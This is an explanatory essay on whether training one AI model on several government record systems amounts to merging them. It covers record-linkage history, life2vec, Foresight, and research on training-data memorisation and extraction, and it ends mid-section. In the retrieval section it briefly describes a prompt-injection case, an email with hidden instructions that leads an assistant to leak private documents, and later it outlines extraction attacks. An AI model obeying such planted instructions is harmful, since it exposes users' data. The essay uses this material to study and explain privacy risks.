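# Does training one model on separate government record systems amount to merging them?

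## What would count as merging two record systems?

A government record system is a collection of records about people that one public body keeps for stated purposes. A tax office keeps one to collect tax, and a public clinic keeps another to treat patients. Laws in many countries limit how public bodies may join these systems, but lawmakers mostly wrote them with files and databases in mind. It is now also possible to train one AI model on the records of several bodies. The trained model contains no table of people, but it may be able to answer questions about them. Whether training it amounts to merging the systems depends on what counts as merging, which people have argued about since computers first made merging practical.

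The debate over merging government records has resumed in the United States. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia and Trujillo (2025), in *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information*, describe the Trump administration as working towards "a single searchable, or perhaps AI-queryable, super database". Congresswoman Trahan's office, in *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), describes immigration authorities merging the output of facial recognition and social media scanning with information from the tax, social security and public health insurance agencies. "AI-queryable" could mean that an AI system looks people up in live databases or, in the harder case, that it learned about them in training.

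### Why states keep records apart

In April 1965 a committee of American social scientists under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles proposed a national data center to preserve federal data and make them usable for research. Kraus (2013), in *Statistical Dèjá Vu*, a history of the proposal, reports that 20 federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punchcards and 30,000 computer tapes, and that researchers often could not find out what existed. Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the government, then reviewed the plan and shifted its emphasis. He argued that researchers lacked "record association", the ability to relate one file's entries to another's, and that the difficulty "does not reside in the assembly of records in a center". Chartrand (1968), in *The Federal Data Center*, a Library of Congress report, lists a feasible starting collection, including 5,300 reels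 of tape from the tax service and 1,900 reels of social security data.

Congress reacted badly to the proposed center. Representative Cornelius Gallagher, who held hearings in July 1966, accepted that nobody intended to compile files on individuals, but he worried about what "an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". According to Kraus, the plan's supporters could not explain to him how their center differed from a system for compiling dossiers. The distinction was hard to draw because linking a tax record to a social security record requires knowing that both concern the same person, and compiling a dossier requires the same ability. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the center until someone had worked out how to protect privacy, and the government never built it.

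The best early account of what people feared came a few years later in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), a report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW). The committee considered a master file on nearly everybody a remote prospect, because unrelated files had different structures and often lacked the information needed to match people with certainty. But it also thought it "not necessary to build a giant national data bank" to feel some of the effects. It described a health system holding records on 14,000 people on and around an Indian reservation. A patient comes in with a scratched wrist and says he caught it on a rusty nail. Staff can see that he was once treated for an emotional disorder, so the scratch now looks like a possible suicide attempt. Without saying that the staff would be wrong to think so, the committee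 used the example to show that a fact recorded on one occasion changes what officials do with a fact from another, and that the person concerned has little say in it.

HEW proposed five principles in response:

- No system of personal records should be secret.
- People should be able to find out what a record says about them and how its keeper uses it.
- They should be able to stop information given for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
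- They should be able to correct it.
- Whoever keeps the records should make sure that they are reliable and take precautions against misuse.

The principles became the basis of the US Privacy Act of 1974. The rule about purposes, which lawyers now call purpose limitation, also appears in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

The U.S. Supreme Court later found, in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), that a compilation can affect a person's privacy more than its separate items do when added together. The case concerned rap sheets, the summaries of arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms that the FBI kept on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and a press group requested Charles Medico's rap sheet under the Freedom of Information Act. They wanted only matters of public record, and they argued that Medico could have almost no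 privacy interest in events that were already public. The Court disagreed. It said that scattered records have a "practical obscurity", and it saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information".

The decision has a narrower legal reach than its language suggests. The Court was interpreting one exemption in a disclosure statute, and it noted that the meaning of privacy in that statute is a separate question from what the Constitution protects. It objected only to the release of the sheets, not to the FBI's having compiled them. But its reasoning that a compiled file differs from its parts, even when it contains no new fact, also applies to merging record systems. That reasoning seems, if anything, stronger for tax and health records, which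 were never public.

### Keys, matching and joins

An invented person, Ana Ruiz, will make the rest easier to follow. Two public bodies hold records about her.

| | Tax office | Public clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Ana Ruiz | Ana Ruiz |
| Number | Taxpayer 40718 | Patient C-226 |
| Other facts | Employer: Norte Bakery. Income: 28,400 | Visits: 3 March, 14 April. Diagnosis: epilepsy |

Her taxpayer number and her patient number are both keys, meaning identifiers that someone can use to find or join a person's records. Neither number appears in the other system, and the two records share only her name.

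Names are bad keys for linking records because, as *The Social Security Number as a Standard Universal Identifier*, a chapter of the HEW report, points out, they are often neither unique nor permanent. People share names, change them on marriage and use different ones in different settings. A good key belongs to only one person, lasts for life and covers everyone. Even the US Social Security number fell short. More than 4.2 million people had two or more numbers. One number was printed on a sample card inside wallets sold in shops in 1938. Many buyers took it for their own, and 5,755 wage earners were recorded as using it by 1943. The HEW committee still opposed creating a better universal number, because a good key makes records easier to link and so gives organisations more reason to link them.

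When two systems share no reliable key, someone has to match them by using a computer to find records of the same person in both. Christen, Schnell and Vidanage (2025) describe how this works in *Information Leakage in Data Linkage*. They divide each record into three parts, $r = (id, qid, pd)$. The $id$ is an arbitrary row number. The $qid$ consists of quasi-identifiers such as name, address and date of birth, which rarely identify anyone singly but often do in combination. The $pd$ is the payload, the facts that someone wants from the record. A program compares the quasi-identifiers of a record from each database, computes a similarity score $sim(r_i, r_j)$, and classifies the pair as a match or a non-match. In their small example, a health database contains a John Eliott of London, born on 23 July 1979, and an education database contains a Jon Elliott of Brixton, born on 23 January 1979.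 The program has to determine whether these are two men or one man whose records contain typing errors.

Once two records count as a match, the software simply puts their payloads side by side under a new match number. A linked file made for research can leave out the names, so it can contain joined facts about Ana even though nobody can look her up in it by name.

Matching also often goes wrong. HEW described the National Driver Register, which let each American state check licence applicants against people who had lost their licences elsewhere. Automated matching produced about 5,000 possible hits a day. Manual screening cut these to about 500, but roughly a quarter of those were still the wrong person, so some 125 people a day might have to prove that they had not lost a licence. The Supreme Court likewise remarked that rap sheets sometimes contained information about other people with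 similar names. Neither HEW nor the Court concluded that such errors meant the records had not been joined. Similarly, an AI model that attaches the wrong diagnosis to Ana may still have merged the two systems.

### Training on records and looking them up

Suppose a ministry takes a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time, and trains it further on both systems. This step is fine-tuning, which *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, defines as continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset.

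In the simplest version, staff first turn each row into text, such as "Ana Ruiz, taxpayer 40718, works at Norte Bakery." The model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers $w$. For each word $x_t$ in the sentence, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. The training program computes the penalty

$$-\log p_w(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

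which is large when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and moves on to other sentences. Ana's clinic record goes through the same process, perhaps thousands of steps later. At no stage does the program compare the two records, score their similarity or decide that the two Ana Ruizes are one woman. When training ends, the ministry can delete every sentence it used and keep only the weights.

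Each of the model's weights has shifted in response to many records, and nobody can point to the weights that hold Ana's diagnosis the way a database administrator can point to a cell in a table. It may still be possible to recover the diagnosis from the model. If so, the model has memorised it, and recovering it is called extraction.

The alternative is retrieval, in which software fetches records when someone asks a question and the model's weights stay the same. If a clinic doctor asks about Ana's last visit, the software queries the clinic's database, which checks that this doctor may see this record. The model then writes an answer from the row that comes back. If the clinic corrects the row at noon, an answer written a minute later will use the correction. If the doctor asks about Ana's income, the tax database can block the request.

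Live queries can merge two systems in effect. An official with permission to search both could have the model put Ana's employer next to her diagnosis, and Dunn recognized in 1965 that associating records matters more than where the tapes are kept. Bhatt and colleagues show how retrieval can leak data when designers are careless. In their scenario, Bob sends Alice an email containing hidden instructions, and when Alice uses an assistant to answer it, the assistant puts documents that only Alice may read into the reply. But these problems concern who may query what, for which purpose, and whether the software enforces those limits. The two databases still exist, each with its own rules, and an auditor can examine both.

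When a model is trained on tax and clinic records, the decision about access happens once, when the tax office and the clinic hand over their files. After that, a person can query the model without going through either database. Bhatt and colleagues write that a model trained on several units' data without access controls "effectively flattens internal data silos". They are writing about companies, and Microsoft sells a product built on their remedy, so their claim warrants some caution. The quoted sentence also describes a risk without quantifying how much data the model reveals. Still, the permissions attached to the original records do not carry over into the model's weights.

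### A test of what a linked database does

A linked database lets people retrieve records about the same person from different systems together. To find out whether a model resembles one, we can list what a well-run linked database lets people do and check whether the model lets them do each of those things. This is more useful than asking whether the model contains the data, since people can argue indefinitely about what a set of weights contains.

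1. *Lookup*: given a key, find the person. Somebody enters 40718 and gets Ana's record.
2. *Joining*: bring both systems' facts about her together, so that her employer appears beside her diagnosis.
3. *Listing*: find people by attribute, for example everyone at Norte Bakery who has epilepsy.
4. *Correction*: change or delete one entry and leave the rest alone.
5. *Access control*: restrict who can see which records, and log who looked.

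Lookup, joining and listing create the danger. Lookup helps an official who already has an interest in Ana, though it also helps Ana when she asks to see her own file. Joining gives that official information that neither office could have given him alone. An official can use listing without a prior interest in anyone. HEW called screening a whole population to find a few people with given characteristics "dragnet behavior", and thought that easy access to a large file encouraged it.

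The same committee had practical reasons for wanting correction and access control as safeguards. It noticed that when one police computer passed arrest records to many others, no one could be certain that a later correction would reach everyone with a copy. It also believed that most leaks came from employees who had permission to use a system but used it for other purposes. Keeping unauthorized people out does little to prevent such leaks, but logging who looked at which records may do more.

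Computer scientists have made a similar comparison to find out whether a model would be good enough to use. Razniewski, Yates and colleagues examined whether language models could replace explicit databases of facts in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (2021). AlKhamissi and colleagues (2022) listed five abilities a model would need to qualify as a knowledge base: access to the knowledge, editing, consistent answers to differently worded questions, reasoning over what is stored, and explainability. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) repeats the list. Ana's case needs a different standard, because a model that is far too unreliable to run a tax office can still reveal her epilepsy to her employer.

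The test is awkward to apply to language models for two reasons. First, they nearly always produce an answer. A database with no entry for Ana returns nothing, but *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023) observes that a language model will "guess" even at facts it never learned. A correct answer about Ana is therefore weak evidence of lookup by itself. We also need to know how often a model that never saw her record would give the same answer. Second, a model may succeed only some of the time. A database finds Ana every time someone enters the right number, but a model might produce her diagnosis in response to one wording and not another. The useful result for lookup, joining and listing is therefore how often the model succeeds, compared with a model that never saw the records.

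Language models have weak built-in safeguards. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* lists the difficulty of editing among their intrinsic flaws as stores of knowledge. Ordinary databases commonly attach permissions to roles, so that a nurse and a tax inspector see different things, but a language model has no built-in "notion of who is asking" (*Role-Conditioned Refusals*, 2025). *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds no fine-grained access control built into current models, and proposes a way to add it. *Permit* (2026) surveys other attempts, including separate add-on modules for different domains and filters outside the model. An operator can put a login page in front of a model and log every question, but the log will not show which records an answer drew on. Bhatt and colleagues identify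 the same problem with output filters, which cannot tell whether a reply comes from training data the user is not allowed to see.

Their remedy is to give a fine-tuned model only to people with permission to read every document in its training data. In Ana's case, only officials cleared to read every tax record and every clinic record could use the model, and most governments presumably have no such officials.

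A model might thus find Ana only sometimes and never produce a complete list of bakery workers with epilepsy, while the same deployment offers no dependable way to fix a wrong diagnosis or keep her employer from asking about her. Adding the five results into one score would be misleading, because weakness in lookup, joining or listing makes the model less dangerous than a linked database, while weakness in correction or access control makes it more dangerous.

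### Three claims that people run together

Someone who objects that the ministry has "merged the databases" may mean that the model stores the records, that it works like a joined database, or that the law treats it as one. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

A model can store two records without joining them. It might recite Ana's tax and clinic records word for word when given the opening of each, yet fail when asked what illness the employee with taxpayer number 40718 has. A model might also work out her diagnosis, without having memorised it, from the pattern of her clinic visits and what it learned about other patients. An official reading that answer would learn much the same thing about her as from a stored copy. Experiments that extract training text therefore give direct evidence about storage but only indirect evidence about joining.

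The legal claim depends on how a statute defines its terms, and those definitions may not match what the technology does. Congresswoman Trahan's office argues that Congress, though worried about computers, designed the Privacy Act mainly around the file cabinet. Such a law might not cover a model that does everything a linked database does, because no one retrieves a record from the model in the sense the drafters had in mind. Conversely, if a law forbids a clinic to pass on its records for a purpose unrelated to treatment, the clinic breaks it as soon as it sends the files to the ministry, even if the finished model retains no information about Ana.

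## Where have models been trained on a population's records?

Research teams have trained models on registers that cover the whole populations of Denmark and England. Both teams drew on several sources, and someone had linked each person's records before training began, so each model learned from one combined history per person. Ana's ministry, which is invented, skips that step.

### life2vec

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, built the model life2vec from Denmark's national registers, which cover about six million people. They used entries from 2008 through 2015. The labour records include salaries, scholarships, social benefits, job types and industries. The health records include visits to doctors and hospitals, with the diagnosis and urgency of each case.

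The team put all the entries about a person, whichever register they came from, into a single list ordered by date, called a life-sequence. Each entry became a short string of artificial words, or tokens. Diagnoses have standard codes that can serve as tokens, but income does not, so the team divided it into 100 bands and gave each band its own token. Each entry also included the person's age and the number of days since 1 January 2008. If Ana lived in Denmark, her sequence might contain a month's pay from a job in baking, then a hospital visit with a diagnosis of epilepsy, then another month's pay.

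Training started with two exercises. In one, the model had to guess hidden tokens from the rest of the sequence. In the other, it had to judge whether the events came in a coherent order. The guessing exercise works much like the next-word penalty described earlier, except that the model can also use what comes after the gap. Since the sequence mixes registers, the model can use a person's pay to improve its guess at a hidden diagnosis, or the other way round. It therefore learns associations between work and health from the start of training.

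The model also learned a good deal about what the tokens mean. Its input didn't specify the order of the income bands, but after training it had arranged all 100 of them from lowest to highest. It placed stomach cancer near other cancers, and travel agents near the aviation industry. Learning these general facts about Danish life does not require memorizing any particular Dane's records.

The team then trained the model further for specific predictions. For people aged 30 to 55, it had to predict who would survive the four years after 1 January 2016. Savcisens and colleagues scored it with a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient,

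$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ count the correct predictions of death and of survival, and $FP$ and $FN$ count the mistakes of each kind. A perfect predictor scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. After a correction for people who had emigrated or gone missing, life2vec scored 0.41, which was 11% better than the alternatives, among them actuarial life tables and simpler neural networks. That is a real improvement, but it leaves the model wrong about many individuals.

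The second task was to predict how people had answered four questions about extraversion, such as whether they preferred jobs with a lot of social contact. life2vec did better than an older type of neural network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. Savcisens and colleagues conclude from the older network's partial success that much of life2vec's versatility comes from the dataset itself. If an older method can achieve a fair part of the same result with the same sequences, then much of the predictive power was already in the data once the registers had been joined.

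life2vec would also do rather badly as a replacement for the joined registers. To get a prediction about Ana, someone has to supply her life-sequence, which the model compresses into a list of numbers called a person-summary. What the summary keeps depends on the task, so one made for predicting death will keep whatever bears on death. Entering her taxpayer number would achieve nothing. In terms of the earlier test, the linked data do the lookup and the joining, and the model adds a forecast. Its weights might still retain some people's sequences, and prediction scores cannot tell us whether they do.

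### Foresight

The English project, Foresight, is larger and caused much more trouble. Researchers at University College London and King's College London developed it to model medical histories. It predicts a patient's next medical event from past ones, which *Foresight AI case study* compares to auto-complete. The case study is by NHS England, which runs the health service in England and says the training data covers more than 10 billion events from about 57 million people between November 2018 and December 2023, or roughly 175 events per person. The events fall into more than 40,000 types. Slides from the project, *UK AI 2025* (2025), give a lower figure of about 8 billion events, from eight datasets. pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'* lists vaccination records, visits to family doctors (GPs), hospital admissions and emergency attendances among the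 sources. According to Ball (2025), in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, the project used Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released for others to build on.

The records had to be linked before a timeline of this kind could be built. The campaign group medConfidential describes the method in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). NHS England replaces each patient's name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a pseudonym, an arbitrary code that stays the same across datasets. The code therefore links a patient's records without naming the patient. According to the group, the wider research programme that included Foresight had received 49 datasets linked in this way.

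medConfidential argues that removing names gives less protection than it seems to. A woman who has given birth three times has three dates in her record that almost certainly no other patient shares. Anyone who knows those dates and can search the data could find her, and could then read every other diagnosis attached to the same pseudonym. The group was writing a complaint against the project, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting it. The joined record is distinctive enough to act as a key by itself.

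NHS England protects the data and the trained model mainly by keeping both inside its Secure Data Environment, a computing system that only approved researchers may use and where staff check results before they leave. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power without access to the data or the model. Restricting who can reach the model's weights makes up for the lack of permissions inside them. This suits a small research team, but it would be harder to maintain for a tool meant to help clinicians and planners throughout the country, because either the model would have to leave the environment or many more people would have to be let in. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) suggests a third option, in which researchers test the model inside the environment and take out only findings, such as which patients benefit from a particular drug.

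The project was stopped by a dispute over what the records could be used for. During the pandemic NHS England began collecting coded GP records under a legal direction that allowed their use only for COVID-19 purposes, as its *GP data for consented research service* confirms. Foresight's launch announcement described wider ambitions. *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, the version published by UCLH BRC, a London research centre that supported the work, mentions heart attacks, new diagnoses and health service planning. It also says that the model was then restricted to Covid-related research and that the team was exploring how to expand its scope.

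In early June 2025 the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) objected to GP data collected for Covid research going into an AI model. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that neither had known about this. Their joint committee asked NHS England to stop the processing and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. In the RCGP's statement (2025), the college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, wanted "to be sure data isn't being used beyond its scope".

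NHS England replied that patient privacy was central to the project and pointed to its strict controls, but it agreed to pause the work while its data protection officer carried out a review. Those controls guard against leaks and have little bearing on the doctors' question of whether training a general model of illness counted as Covid research.

Foresight's approval was also disputed. NHS England normally sends requests for data to an independent advisory group, and requests for GP data also go to a panel that includes the BMA and the RCGP. In its July 2025 complaint to the ICO, medConfidential said that Foresight had gone to neither. It had instead gone through a board run by Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity, as part of a programme on heart disease and Covid that dated from 2020. The launch announcement described the approval processes as rigorous. According to the complaint,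 minutes from 5 June 2025 show that NHS England suspended Foresight and ended the arrangement that let HDR UK approve projects. The advisory group looked at the other projects waiting under that arrangement and declined to support most of them.

The regulator's decision is hard to establish. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in its log of information requests, shows that it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model. The available account of the outcome comes from medConfidential, one of the complainants. In *The Adolescent Health Study*, written after August 2026, the group says the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, the organisation legally responsible for deciding why and how the data were used. It adds that the ICO accepted the description of Foresight as a Covid project because NHS England had accepted it from HDR UK.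 The group thinks HDR UK misled the regulator. Its account is openly hostile, and the investigation report does not appear to be public.

The researchers published a preprint about the model in August 2026. According to a passage that medConfidential quotes from it, before the pause they had trained several versions, including one on the full training data, and had used them to predict direct and indirect outcomes of Covid. They had calculated overall performance figures but had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. So a model trained on the records of nearly everyone in England exists, but outsiders have no checked results by which to judge it. In 2025, medConfidential complained that the project had no plan for showing that the model did not contain personal data. If that is right, nobody knows how much of the records someone could recover from it.

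The project was still on hold when the group wrote. In the meantime, government directions issued in February 2026 have opened the GP data to research beyond Covid, according to NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*. The directions cover only studies whose participants have consented, and the 57 million people whose records were used for Foresight were not asked for consent.

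### Linking before training and linking by training

A third model comes closer to the ministry's method. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an existing language model with 24 billion weights on data from about 65,000 people in a long-running German household survey. They wrote out each person's life events in order, in words: a woman finishes school at 18, becomes a nurse, marries at 26, is diagnosed with high blood pressure at 52. Given a life up to a random point, the model predicted the next type of event correctly 61.6% of the time. It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly 35.3% of the time, against 15.0% for the best competing method. The model could learn from so few people because its earlier training had already captured roughly what an apprenticeship or a diagnosis was, so a government that wanted something similar might not need everybody's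 records.

The data came from survey volunteers, not government files, but two of the results bear on linking. The first is that 96% of the lives in the test set were unique by the eighth event, even though the survey data had only 20 types of event. A life is more likely to be unique in a sample than in a whole country, because a sample has far fewer people. But Foresight's records distinguish 40,000 types of event, so the result still makes medConfidential's argument about the mother of three more plausible.

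In the other test, Liu and colleagues inserted one random event into a person's history and asked the model to find it, which it did 93.9% of the time. The model had evidently learned something about which events belong together in one life, and software that matches records without a key could use such knowledge. But noticing that a spell of military service does not fit Ana's life is much easier than working out which of thousands of people it belongs to, as matching software would have to do.

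In all three projects, the researchers trained on data in which each person's events were already grouped together. For life2vec and Foresight, they had merged separate sources during data preparation. This left evidence that an auditor could examine without knowing anything about neural networks, such as a file of sequences, a pseudonym and a program that sorted events by date. If a law or a promise to patients forbade joining those sources, the breach would have occurred before training, and deleting the model would not separate the records again.

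The penalties used in training show why the ministry's case is different. Suppose that it had first joined Ana's records into one sequence. At some point the program would compute something like

$$-\log p_w(\text{epilepsy} \mid \text{Norte Bakery},\ 28{,}400,\ \text{visit on 3 March})$$

and adjust the weights so that her job and income made her diagnosis more probable. The training would be directly teaching the model to connect the two systems. If the ministry leaves the records apart, the program computes two separate penalties:

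$$-\log p_w(\text{epilepsy} \mid \text{Ana Ruiz, patient C-226})$$

$$-\log p_w(\text{Norte Bakery} \mid \text{Ana Ruiz, taxpayer 40718})$$

Neither penalty involves both facts, so any link between Ana's job and her illness has to come from the shared weights and the shared name. If the ministry also replaced her name with a different pseudonym in each system, the model could link the two only through general patterns, such as which jobs people with epilepsy tend to have.

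An organisation might train on unjoined records because the law forbids joining them, because it has no reliable key for matching them, or because it wants one assistant that can answer questions about every department's files. Among governments, the United States is the obvious place to look for a case, because federal data is being consolidated there. No public document seems to show a US agency training a model on several record systems, as opposed to letting software search them. That is fairly weak evidence that none has done so, because such training can go unnoticed. According to medConfidential, Foresight began in 2023, and the bodies that represent England's family doctors learned what it was doing with their patients' records only after the publicity in 2025.

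## How much of the records can a model give back?

If a ministry trained a model on its files without announcing it, outsiders would have to examine the model to try to work out what it had retained, and the ministry itself might not know. Researchers have several tests for measuring retention, but these can produce quite different results for the same model.

### Measuring memorisation

In the most common test, the tester takes a training text they already have, gives the model the opening, and checks whether it continues with exactly the words that followed. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) call this discoverable extraction in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. Testers often supply 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and require the next 50 to match. For Ana, they would type "Ana Ruiz, taxpayer 40718, works at" and look for "Norte Bakery". The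 test suits an auditor who holds the files, but an outsider may not know how a record begins.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues studied attackers who have no prior knowledge of the training data. Broadly, such an attacker collects many outputs and picks out the ones that look copied. With $200 of queries to an early version of ChatGPT, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training text word for word. That is a minimum, since another method or a larger budget might have recovered more. But the attacker can't choose which passages come out, so this would be a poor way to find Ana in particular.

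Both tests usually record a yes or a no. But chat software usually picks words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Hayes and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that the model produces a particular target $z$ in one try, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p_z = \prod_t p_w(z_t \mid \text{prompt}, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Someone who asks $n$ times sees the target at least once with probability $1-(1-p_z)^n$. To reach a probability of $p$, they need

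$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

tries. If a model gives Ana's true income in 5% of its answers, 45 questions give a 90% chance of seeing it.

The yes-or-no test normally makes the model choose the most likely token at every step, so it can miss memorised text. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the right continuation had a 16.2% chance of appearing when the model chose partly at random, but the yes-or-no test missed it because the correct 37th token was the model's second choice. They also tested Pythia, an open model, on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in its training data. For a version with 2.8 billion weights, the yes-or-no test extracted 1.3% of the emails, while unlimited tries would have extracted up to 9.04%.

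A model might produce a text by chance if given enough tries, so Hayes and colleagues ran the same calculation on emails that were not in Pythia's training data. With 500,000 tries, 4.4% of the training emails each had at least a 90% chance of being produced, compared with 0.3% of the other emails. This difference is the best evidence that Pythia had memorized the extracted emails.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, build such a comparison into the definition. They count only what the trained model adds to a reference model, which stands for general knowledge. In bits, they estimate the memorisation of a text $x$ as

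$$\log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{trained}}(x),\ p_{\text{reference}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

Suppose a model trained on other bakers' incomes, but not on Ana's record, gives her true income a probability of 1 in 128. If the ministry's model gives it a probability of 1 in 2, the ministry's model has retained six bits of information about her income.

None of these measures directly shows what an official could learn by asking the model an ordinary question. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that the amount a model can recite does not necessarily predict what someone can learn from it by asking ordinary questions. A ministry whose model never recited a record would still need to test it by asking it about people.

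### Repetition, size and further training

The largest influences on memorisation are how often a text occurs in training and how big the model is. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied both using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its training data included a web page that listed links to online discussions, some of them many times. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, could reproduce every link they checked that occurred at least 33 times, but none that occurred 17 times or fewer. A medium version reproduced about half of the frequent links, and the smallest reproduced none unless it was given part of the link.

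A model can reproduce fine-tuning data after even less repetition. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset, each between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before each item and checked whether the reply contained the item. Two of the four models, one with one billion weights and one with two billion, reproduced at least half of the items planted 10 times. A third, with one billion weights, reproduced at least half only when the items were planted 50 times. The fourth, whose original training had used differential privacy (a mathematical limit on the influence of any one piece of data), did not reproduce half of the items at any number of copies tested.

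Training made three passes through the data, so the model processed an item with 10 copies 30 times. Ten copies is not many for a government file. If Ana's employer reports her pay every month, her name, number and workplace appear 12 times in one year's records. But Noor and colleagues were also training their models to pick out personal details from text, which may have made extraction easier. Results also differed between models of similar size, so no particular number of copies is safe.

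People may be able to get a record's contents out of a model without using the record's wording, or even its language. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, fine-tuned three models for ten passes on English texts about invented people, then asked about those people by name in six languages. Asking by name is closer to the lookup in the earlier test. Each correct token scored 1 if the model ranked it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. For email addresses, one model averaged 0.561 in English and 0.537 in Chinese. Guessing probably raised these scores, since people often build email addresses from their names.

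Later training can also make it possible to extract memorised data that had seemed inaccessible. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that training three models on harmless factual questions made it easier to extract Enron email addresses they had already memorised. The models never produced any of a set of decoy addresses absent from their training data, so they were recalling addresses rather than inventing plausible ones. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes researchers fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then extracting pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had learned earlier. If the ministry trains its model further after testing it, even on something unrelated, it will have to test it again.

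### Room for a whole population

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts about a population a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people, chose each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer at random, and wrote the facts up as short biographies. The random choices meant that a model could not work out the facts from anything else. After enough training, models of many sizes and several designs stored about 2 bits per weight. The models could also answer questions about the facts, such as when a given person was born.

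Morris and colleagues used strings of random tokens and got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained tiny models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, for a million steps.

Suppose a government wants to store 200 bits about each of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States. That makes 68 billion bits, or 8.5 gigabytes. The two estimates give

$$\frac{68 \text{ billion}}{2} = 34 \text{ billion weights} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{68 \text{ billion}}{3.6} \approx 19 \text{ billion weights}$$

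This isn't a large model. LifeSentence, the model of German life histories, has 24 billion weights.

Two hundred bits can hold only a small part of a person's record, however. A number that identifies one person among 340 million takes about 28 bits, and an income in one of life2vec's 100 bands takes 7. A medical event with one of Foresight's 40,000 codes and a date within five years takes about 26. So 200 bits would cover a tax number, an income and six medical events, but Foresight's patients averaged about 175 events each. Storing all 10 billion of those events would take around 130 billion weights at 2 bits each. The actual number would be lower, because many medical events are predictable from earlier ones.

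The amount of training is a bigger obstacle than the size of the model. Allen-Zhu and Li reached 2 bits per weight only after training the model on each fact 1,000 times. With 100 repetitions, the figure fell to 1 bit, which would double the model to 68 billion weights. If each person's record takes 50 tokens, training on 340 million records 1,000 times means processing 17 trillion tokens. Morris and colleagues mention a leading 2024 model trained on 15 trillion. A large AI company could do this, but few ministries would. An agency with records on one million people would need to process only 50 billion tokens.

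A model can also store less from the records when they are mixed with other text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts useless text with one part biographies, the amount of biographical information the model could store fell by a factor of 20 if it saw each fact 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if it saw each fact 1,000 times. Putting a special marker in front of every biography reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. If government records all begin with the same few words, those words might already serve as such a marker.

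Both estimates come from models that learned nothing else. A ministry would more likely fine-tune an existing model, whose weights already hold a great deal, and might adjust only a small added set of weights, as Noor and colleagues did. The calculation could therefore overstate how much the model can store. But Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier studies underestimated capacity because they trained models too briefly and didn't tune the training settings enough. They found that a small increase in a model's width let it memorise far more facts. However, their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, which is too few to infer much about records on 340 million people. Their models also had a separate table with an entry for every person or thing in the data, so the table grew with the data.

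### Models trained on health records

A model can have room for a fact without learning it, as a recent test on hospital data illustrates. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 49.5 million weights on the records of 228,508 patients. Each record was a timeline of coded events, as in life2vec and Foresight.

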